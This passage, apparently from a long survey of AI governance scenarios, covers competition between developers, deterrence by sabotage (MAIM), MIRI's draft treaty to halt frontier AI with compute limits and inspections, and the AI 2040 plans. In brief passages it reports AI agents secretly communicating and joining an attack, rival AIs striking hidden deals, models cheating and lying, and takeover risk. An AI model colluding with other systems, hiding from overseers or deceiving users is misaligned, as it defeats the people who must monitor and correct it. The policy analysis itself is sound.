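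Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging the release of open models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They therefore want policymakers to adopt those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also says the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example because AI starts improving itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study this possibility. In its first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote on their own. That result is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, because AI can speed up human researchers without being able to replace them.

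Slow adoption is a strong argument against the faster parts of Critch's stories. It is a weaker argument against Kulveit and colleagues, since a process that takes 40 years can still end with people having no influence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into tasks that AI has not yet automated, including controlling AI itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do those tasks better too, which would leave people with no tasks to move into.

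### When competition fails as a check

The case for many developers is weakest if a single system can do enormous harm. If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one is, which helps if one aligned system is enough. But if each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, through misuse or its own goals, there is also a 65% chance that at least one does. The benefit of having many systems therefore depends on whether defenders can stop the worst one. Defenders can often stop software attacks if they find flaws first and install repairs quickly. An engineered disease is harder to stop once it has spread, so controlling the materials needed to make it is especially important. Developers also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights.

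The ten systems may not be independent either. Frontier developers use similar methods, data and tests, so a flaw in one system may well exist in all of them, in which case ten systems are no safer than one.

Competitive pressure also gives developers a reason to cut safety, as in the race model. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a counterexample. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and closed. But they also describe how social media companies copied one another's most addictive features, while regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm. Gradual disempowerment looks more like the social media case, because nobody would be able to trace the lost influence of voters or workers to one product, so the market would not punish the company responsible.

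Finally, AI systems might cooperate with one another instead of acting as checks. In *AI 2027*, rival AIs make a deal without their governments' knowledge, and in Critch's story, three organisations cooperate to divide the Earth. METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that many of them had joined in an attack on another company. This shows that people who rely on AI systems to watch one another need to check that the systems are really separate. The case does not show whether systems from rival companies would cooperate, because the agents all came from one developer.

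These objections apply mainly when many developers race without rules. Wide access can also be combined with coordination. *AI 2040*, for example, describes spreading AI widely under an international agreement.

### The frontier in late 2026

At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or very near the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of many benchmarks and is three points behind on another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind those two, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The frontier is multipolar by this count, but all three companies are American, so the US government could in principle merge them or take control of them all.

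The best models with freely available weights are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. The strongest at the start of December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026). Alibaba says its Qwen4-Max rivals the American models, but it has not released the weights. Comparisons of public models leave out the stronger ones that the leading American companies keep in-house, so they probably understate the American lead.

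Followers can narrow the gap by **distillation**, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. How much it has helped them is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one factor among several.

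Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, lets a follower catch up faster than the leader's lead suggests. The lead is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability at the leader's past pace. Catch-up time is how long the follower actually needs if the leader stops. If a follower is eight months behind but distillation lets it move twice as fast as the leader did, it will draw level in four months. A leader that stops for six months to work on safety will therefore lose its lead. The follower can also copy the leader's skills without copying its safeguards.

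However, a follower can only distil a model it can query. If a company keeps its best model in-house for research, others can't distil it, so distillation narrows the gap between public models more than the gap between the best internal ones. If a fast takeoff began, a leader could stop releasing its newest models and pull away, even if its rivals had kept up for years. Followers could still catch up by stealing models and research secrets. Christiano told Patel that the companies' security is too weak to prevent such theft, and that they should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect both.

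## Rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage

If a leader's security is too weak to stop followers from stealing its models, it may also be too weak to stop them from damaging its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on that weakness in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect powerful states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give one country dominance over the rest. A state that foresees this has less reason to start such a project. They call the arrangement **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction**, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have led to the destruction of both.

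This scenario involves two or more rival states, usually the United States and China. Takeoff can be fast, but it has to last long enough for a rival to notice and act. The states need little coordination, because fear of sabotage restrains each side even without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this situation to arise by default, and Barnett and Scher, who call it the "Threat of Sabotage", agree that it may. MAIM restrains both countries, unlike the plan in *AI 2040* to sabotage China's programme.

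### What the threat requires

A state with the only superintelligence could invent weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including ways to disable nuclear arsenals. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never use them. They would also suffer if the project lost control of its AI, so Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think even the state's allies would have reason to worry. For a threat of sabotage to prevent such a project, four things have to be true:

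1. **Each side can see the other's progress.** At first it relies on spying, and later perhaps on inspections.
2. **Each side can disrupt the other's project.** Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for their chips is also fragile.
3. **Each side knows roughly where the threshold lies.** The main proposed threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs designing their successors.
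4. **Each side believes the other would act.** It has to expect an attack even though the attacker would be risking a wider conflict.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which tests the scheme against standard deterrence theory, adds that the threatened damage has to outweigh what a state hopes to gain. This is hard to achieve when the state might gain permanent dominance.

### The ladder of escalation

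Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses by severity. A state might begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres, physical strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder actions gives the other side a chance to back down and shows how seriously the attacker takes the matter.

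The paper recommends that states explain this ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections could help states distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, and joint off-switches could let them stop a project without bombing it.

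MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is **nonproliferation**, which here means keeping terrorists and other rogue actors from using AI to build a biological weapon or attack vital infrastructure. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect model weights, and AI systems would have safeguards against misuse. The third is **competitiveness**. Each country would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and the United States would make more of its own chips instead of depending on Taiwan.

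Nonproliferation requires enough security to stop criminals from stealing a company's models, but deterrence by sabotage works only if a rival state can still get in. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. Only the highest level would reliably stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose reaching level 5. However, a state that can sabotage a model can probably steal it too. Theft would narrow the leader's advantage, making an attack less necessary, but it would also put a dangerous model in more hands.

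### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name invites a comparison with nuclear weapons, but the two kinds of deterrence work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack, which is a distinct event | Progress past a threshold that may be hard to define |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
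| Harm to the target | Destruction of the country | Delay or loss of an AI project, at least at first |
| Condition for stability | Each side's weapons can survive a first strike | Each side's AI projects remain open to attack |
| Need to identify the attacker | Essential | Useful but not essential |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states have something more stable |

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear red lines, good visibility and reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM works by stopping a project early and so does not need retaliation, and a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. This answers the point about retaliation, although the proposers' own article for a general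 audience, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, said that a destabilising project should "provoke retaliation".

The difference in harm is more serious, because a country that starts a nuclear war risks losing everything, while a country that starts a superintelligence project may risk only the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival stops it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because that state has to spend time and money on protection and may choose less provocative methods. They add that if the state ignores every warning, its rivals will know that it is hostile and can "consider sober next steps". But by then deterrence has failed, and the next steps could include war.

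### Can a rival see what is happening?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are easier to watch than the ideas that make them more productive. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior American officials said it surprised them. A state that counted only chips could miss a similar advance, or see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that the rival had begun a bid for superintelligence.

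Closer access would help, but perhaps less than expected. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was very uncertain even though the company cooperated. A foreign intelligence service would have to estimate the speed-up at several companies without their cooperation, and possibly despite disinformation. Spying can also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, because the same operation can be used to monitor a project or to steal from it.

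Inspections would give better evidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues say states can use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat and needs the threat to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja see the process as gradual. States already spy on one another, so they can begin with crude threats based on what their spies find and bargain for better access. This could plausibly solve the problem, but the early period, when evidence is poorest, would be the most dangerous.

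An attack might also come too late if a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections it would take months to years, which agrees with the forecasts described earlier. But several months is not long for a government to detect a recursion, agree on what it means, try the lower rungs of the ladder and wait to see whether they have worked.

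### Delay is easier than prevention

A developer that discovers a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy of its model. Physical damage is harder to undo, but it is difficult to inflict everywhere at once. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may be spread across sites with different owners and equipment, and operators can cut the power when they notice an attack.

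MIRI's author also knew of no tabletop exercise, including those connected with *AI 2027*, in which sabotage halted AI development. In these exercises, the United States and China usually sabotage each other and both continue more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The exercises also reflect the assumptions of the people who run them, so they are weak evidence about what real attacks could do.

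Delay alone may not deter a state that values winning very highly. If it thinks superintelligence is worth ten times the cost of trying, on a simple calculation it will keep trying unless sabotage cuts its chance of success below 10%. Leaders who dislike risk might stop sooner. MIRI concludes that a threat strong enough to change a determined state's mind would probably have to include targets unrelated to AI, which makes escalation more likely.

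Delaney describes a subtler form of sabotage, in which China inserts malicious code into an American model or merely claims to have done so. If American commanders could not rule this out, they might not trust the model with military decisions, and the United States would lose much of the advantage it had hoped to gain. This could work even if training finished on schedule. The United States could put data centres underground or spread training across many sites, but that would take time and give China a chance to catch up.

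### Vague thresholds and mistaken strikes

AI research is becoming automated gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a recursion begins. A state could take a series of small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threshold can deter people even if nobody knows exactly where it is. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. A rival can also use mild sabotage to warn a developer that it has gone too far.

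Vagueness about the line may therefore be tolerable when both sides want to stay well away from it, but it is more dangerous when normal business keeps bringing them closer. A company that trains a better programming model also improves its ability to automate AI research, whether or not it is seeking dominance. Its government may see this as routine, while a rival sees it as the start of recursive self-improvement.

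The rival must then either wait for better evidence or attack on the evidence it has. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of beginning a real bid for dominance in any year. Its rival's spies would detect 90% of real bids, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About two-thirds of all alarms would be false, so a state that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a project that posed no such threat.

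Mutual suspicion makes this worse. According to AI Frontiers, a state may think its rival is about to attack because the rival believes it is close to superintelligence, and so attack first. The choice becomes even more dangerous if cyberdefences improve so much that only missiles can stop a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a government that risks nuclear war by firing at a data centre because it wrongly believes a secret frontier model is being trained there.

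Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but attribute them to the pursuit of superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened states might attack anyway, and that agreed steps and inspections would make their behaviour more predictable. This is a good argument for MAIM over an uncontrolled race if states are already prepared to use force, but it is less convincing if many are not yet considering force. Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage in self-defence to become more acceptable under international norms, which would make mistaken attacks easier to justify too.

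### How likely is it to work?

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country that threatens it:

- China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both of those happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

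Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The probabilities are personal judgments. Raising each by ten points would increase the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten would reduce it to 15%.

The first step depends on how large a lead superintelligence would bring. China might expect to keep up by copying or stealing American models, and would then have little reason to attack. Even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear missile, leaving China able to defend itself. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI transforming deterrence. If governments share that scepticism, they may act too late, even if the strategic reasoning is sound.

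The final step may be easier if the restraint applies to both sides. If China were frightened enough to attack American data centres, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, and an American president could agree to a joint slowdown more easily than to slowing down alone.

### Deterrence, racing and cooperation

*Against racing to AGI* asks whether a country that cares only about its own interests should race, deter its rivals or cooperate with them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the usual case for racing and change the payoffs as they add each objection. Each payoff is a number for what one country gets in a given situation.

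| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding doubts about the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. The dangers added next include misaligned takeover, misuse, preventive war and less time for safety research. The winner's advantage is doubtful because rivals may steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and it may lose control of its own AI.

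The last row is a stag hunt, in which a country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and race if it expects its rival to race. With these numbers, holding back is better if the chance that the rival will hold back is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful, so the one-in-three figure is just an illustration.

The conclusion depends heavily on that last change. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The dangers of racing and the doubts about the prize therefore do not justify restraint unless cooperation brings some further benefit, such as shared safety research or a lower risk of war. Deterrence can help by making it less rewarding to race alone. If the threat of sabotage cut that payoff from 3 to 1 in the last row, a country would need only a one-in-five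 chance that its rival would hold back to make doing the same worthwhile.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether states should pursue deterrence, partly because it may not last. Sabotage works best against large data centres, but developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without them by using better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard the standoff as temporary. It could hold back the most advanced projects for some years while knowledge of how to build superintelligence kept spreading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore prefer agreements with verification and enforcement, which could reduce the danger of a race with less risk of war.

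Another alternative is to make a rival's success less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare to withstand aggression by a rival with more advanced AI. A country confident that it could survive being behind would have less reason to race or strike first. In the race model's terms, this approach lowers enmity, but it offers little protection if the rival loses control of its AI.

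### What states do with the time

If sabotage or the fear of it slows AI development, researchers have more time to study each generation of models before the next arrives. A credible threat from abroad could also give a government a reason to stop development when tests show that a model is dangerous, even if competition would otherwise force the developer to continue.

But the threat of sabotage depends on how capable a project is, so a state can avoid an attack without doing any safety research. It could keep its AI just below the level that would provoke an attack and spend the time protecting its data centres, spying on its rivals and preparing to move quickly if the standoff ends. Secrecy would also make it harder for researchers in different countries to share safety methods. Delaney therefore calculates the value of a successful standoff by multiplying the chance that people solve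 alignment in the time it provides by how good a future shared by the United States and China would be.

A standoff could make alignment harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that countries would train their best systems to outwit and overpower a rival, which may encourage the systems to seek power. They acknowledge that countries would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so the added danger is uncertain.

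States could push rivals towards safer research by threatening to sabotage only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion without human oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the standoff might eventually end in a slow recursion under close supervision. The supervisors would then need a reliable way to tell whether each new system had the intended goals, and threats of sabotage cannot provide one.

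## Countries agree to halt frontier development

Threats of sabotage may slow AI development, but each country still has to guess what its rivals are building. A treaty could instead require every country to stop frontier development and let the others check that it has. The most detailed proposal comes from the technical governance team at MIRI. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher compared a halt with three other courses and judged only the halt acceptable. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft treaty with 15 articles. The halt would cover every developer in the world and have no end date, and it could last for decades. The team wants it to begin before anyone builds AI that automates AI research, because it thinks such AI could lead to superintelligence within months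 or a few years.

### Why MIRI rejects the alternatives

| Trajectory | What happens | Misaligned takeover | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Governments leave most decisions to AI companies | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
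| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold each other back with threats | Middling | Low | High | Middling |
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Middling |

Barnett and Scher based the ratings on their own judgment. They see no way for Light-Touch to last, because companies would eventually release models that help people make biological weapons, or have them stolen, and governments would step in. The US National Project would have to stay ahead, avoid a war, align its AI and then turn its advantage into lasting control without abusing it. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper adds that under the Threat of Sabotage, countries might still build dangerous systems for commercial reasons even if none sought dominance.

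The argument depends mostly on the premise that researchers will not solve alignment in time while developers compete. Barnett and Scher think a solution may take decades, but AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than ten years. If so, it hardly matters which country wins the race, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. They also assume that defences cannot keep up with threats such as engineered diseases, and that governments could agree on a halt and enforce it. If alignment turned out to be easy, a national project would still risk war and dictatorship, but the case for giving up decades of progress would be much weaker.

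Scher and colleagues support the premise by pointing to easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still trick models into breaking their developers' rules, and models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to their users. These failures are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but weak evidence about how long it would take to develop better ones.

The treaty paper also makes the more modest argument that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. More people can accept this argument, but a halt brings dangers of its own, so it has to remove more risk than it adds.

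Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones may not be safe to rely on. The AI Futures Project recommends a verified slowdown instead.

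Barnett and Scher accept that governments do not want a halt today. For now, they ask for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that would let countries stop if they chose to. People who worry mainly about terrorism or war could support that too.

### Limits on training and chips

The treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their draft sets four rules:

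- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any permitted run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, after a review of its code and data.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

The main limit is lower than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Existing models face a stricter limit because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are free to download, so nobody can recall them, but a ban on large-scale further training could keep them from becoming much more capable.

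*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit total training computation. MIRI's limit is the strictest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. One of the others bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two ban it above 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's limit low because nobody knows how much computation makes training dangerous, and they describe their figures as best guesses.

To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The table shows how long chip groups of different sizes would need for a training run, and by when Scher and colleagues want countries to have found them.

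| Computing power, in H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

In every row except the first, inspectors would find the group of chips shortly before it could finish a banned run. The largest data centres could finish one in hours, but they are too big to hide from satellites. This timetable comes from an appendix. The treaty text is stricter and gives countries 120 days to declare every group above the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

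### Ways to cheat

A government that wanted to cheat could hide chips it already has. Other countries would look for them using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to a million H100 chips into China. A thousand of those chips in one secret building could finish a banned training run in 12 days.

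A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host has to grant access within 24 hours of approval. The approval is a weak point because it needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. The first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no country has ever used the convention's challenge inspections. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but the two main rivals would still rely largely on their own spies.

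Making new chips in secret would be much harder. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. The cap matters because growth in computing power during a pause shortens the time a covert project needs to match the most advanced AI built before the pause (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

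A company might also train a forbidden model on declared chips while claiming only to run existing models. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could require slow cables. They could also measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites would get less intrusive checks, which would make the treaty easier to accept but leave some of the most likely hiding places less closely watched. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips could reduce the need for inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop.

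Someone could instead link many small groups of chips, each below the limit, over the internet. The treaty treats chips that work together as one group, even if they are far apart, and restricts research on training models this way. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing such methods.

### Restricting research

Better algorithms would undermine all these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Barnett gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and at 60 the same drop would take less than 14 months. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to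 monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong.

The treaty therefore restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, could continue. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

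Limits on chips alone cannot enforce a halt. Scher cites a finding that developers needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to develop about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large tests are easier to detect. The treaty also restricts training runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques, so a secret discovery would be of little use in a declared data centre.

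Scher describes 28 ways to check compliance and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective against covert projects. At known companies, an AI could review code and flag possible violations without showing trade secrets to inspectors. Checking compliance is more manageable because few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff.

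Scher's informal and speculative estimate is that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold saving in computation would take about 42 years instead of four at the slower rate, and about 11 years at the faster one. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because each additional researcher in a crowded field tends to add less than the one before. The estimate also assumes that people do the research, but AI systems are much easier to copy and hide than people.

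Under this part of the treaty, governments would decide what scientists may study, teach and publish, and would interview them about their work. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop progress. They cite a US law that treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. That precedent is weak because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law violates free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Court could rule. Knowledge of AI is also spread across many companies and universities, which makes it harder to keep secret. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments could misuse some of the methods for checking compliance to repress political opponents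 or suppress legitimate research.

### Countries that refuse or leave

A halt by only the most cautious countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. They expect nearly all countries to join if both superpowers do, partly because members would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to nonmembers. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips during that year.

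If any country, including one that never signed, tried to build superintelligence, members could start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, air strikes. The other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. A single member could act on what it considers credible evidence, and the Council would review the decision only afterwards. This brings back some of the dangers of deterrence by sabotage, including attacks based on mistaken intelligence, although inspections should make mistakes rarer.

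Nuclear treaties have a worrying record. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive even one such failure with superintelligence. They mention stronger safeguards that their draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's AI chips.

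### Concentrated power and lost benefits

The treaty gives two governments a great deal of power. Other countries can suggest changes, but only the Council can adopt them. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This reply is in tension with the rest of their case, which depends on the first superintelligence probably being misaligned, so that nobody would control it. The reply is therefore more persuasive to readers who are optimistic about alignment. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting authoritarian control as no lower under a halt than under Light-Touch. MIRI thinks the risk would be relatively low if many countries built the off switch together, and more severe if one country imposed a halt after winning a race.

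People would also give up whatever benefits better AI would have brought, including medical advances. Existing models would stay in use, and the treaty allows exceptions for technologies such as self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including losses for industry and investors, the end of the American lead in AI, and leaks of secrets through inspections. They do not estimate how large these drawbacks would be.

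A longer halt would have greater downsides, and the suggested conditions for ending it are demanding. Researchers would need years of success with alignment problems and broad agreement that their methods work. Countries would need strong protection against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to continue development. Because the Council decides by consensus, either superpower could also prolong the halt after the other thought it was safe to end it.

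### Reaching a treaty in time

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. They sketch a gradual path, similar to the history of nuclear arms control:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start research on verification.
2. They set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other about large training runs.
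3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full treaty takes effect.

Only then would the world work through the remaining safety and social problems and, eventually, build superintelligence.

Small steps are easier to agree on, but a halt may become harder to enforce while countries take them. Barnett considers some changes almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of models that could cause a catastrophe or help build one that could. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Once a model can do AI research well, a ban on large training runs no longer stops progress, because anyone with a copy and some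 hidden chips can keep looking for better algorithms.

The draft treaty lets existing models keep running, partly because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption. A treaty signed now would probably need, from the start, a way to check how people use existing models. Many companies already screen requests for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list fairly easily. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every relevant chip would be much harder.

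## AI 2040: five plans from full-speed race to shutdown

A halt gives safety researchers time, but it also stops progress on the AI systems they would study and use. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project instead recommends a verified slowdown, in which the United States and China keep improving AI at a pace each can check and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and five co-authors also sketch four alternatives, ranging from a full-speed race to an indefinite shutdown. All five plans start with no developer far ahead and AI on course to automate AI research in 2030. They differ in how much companies and governments coordinate.

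### Political will and time for safety work

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, an earlier set of plans by co-author Ryan Greenblatt (2025), ranks possible futures by how much political will exists to prevent misaligned takeover. More political will gives the leaders a longer lead, which they can use to work on safety.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
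| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

In Plan C, the company uses its few months to reach the point where it can hand the work over to AI, even if its methods are still crude. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He advised people to work mainly on Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders have the most influence.

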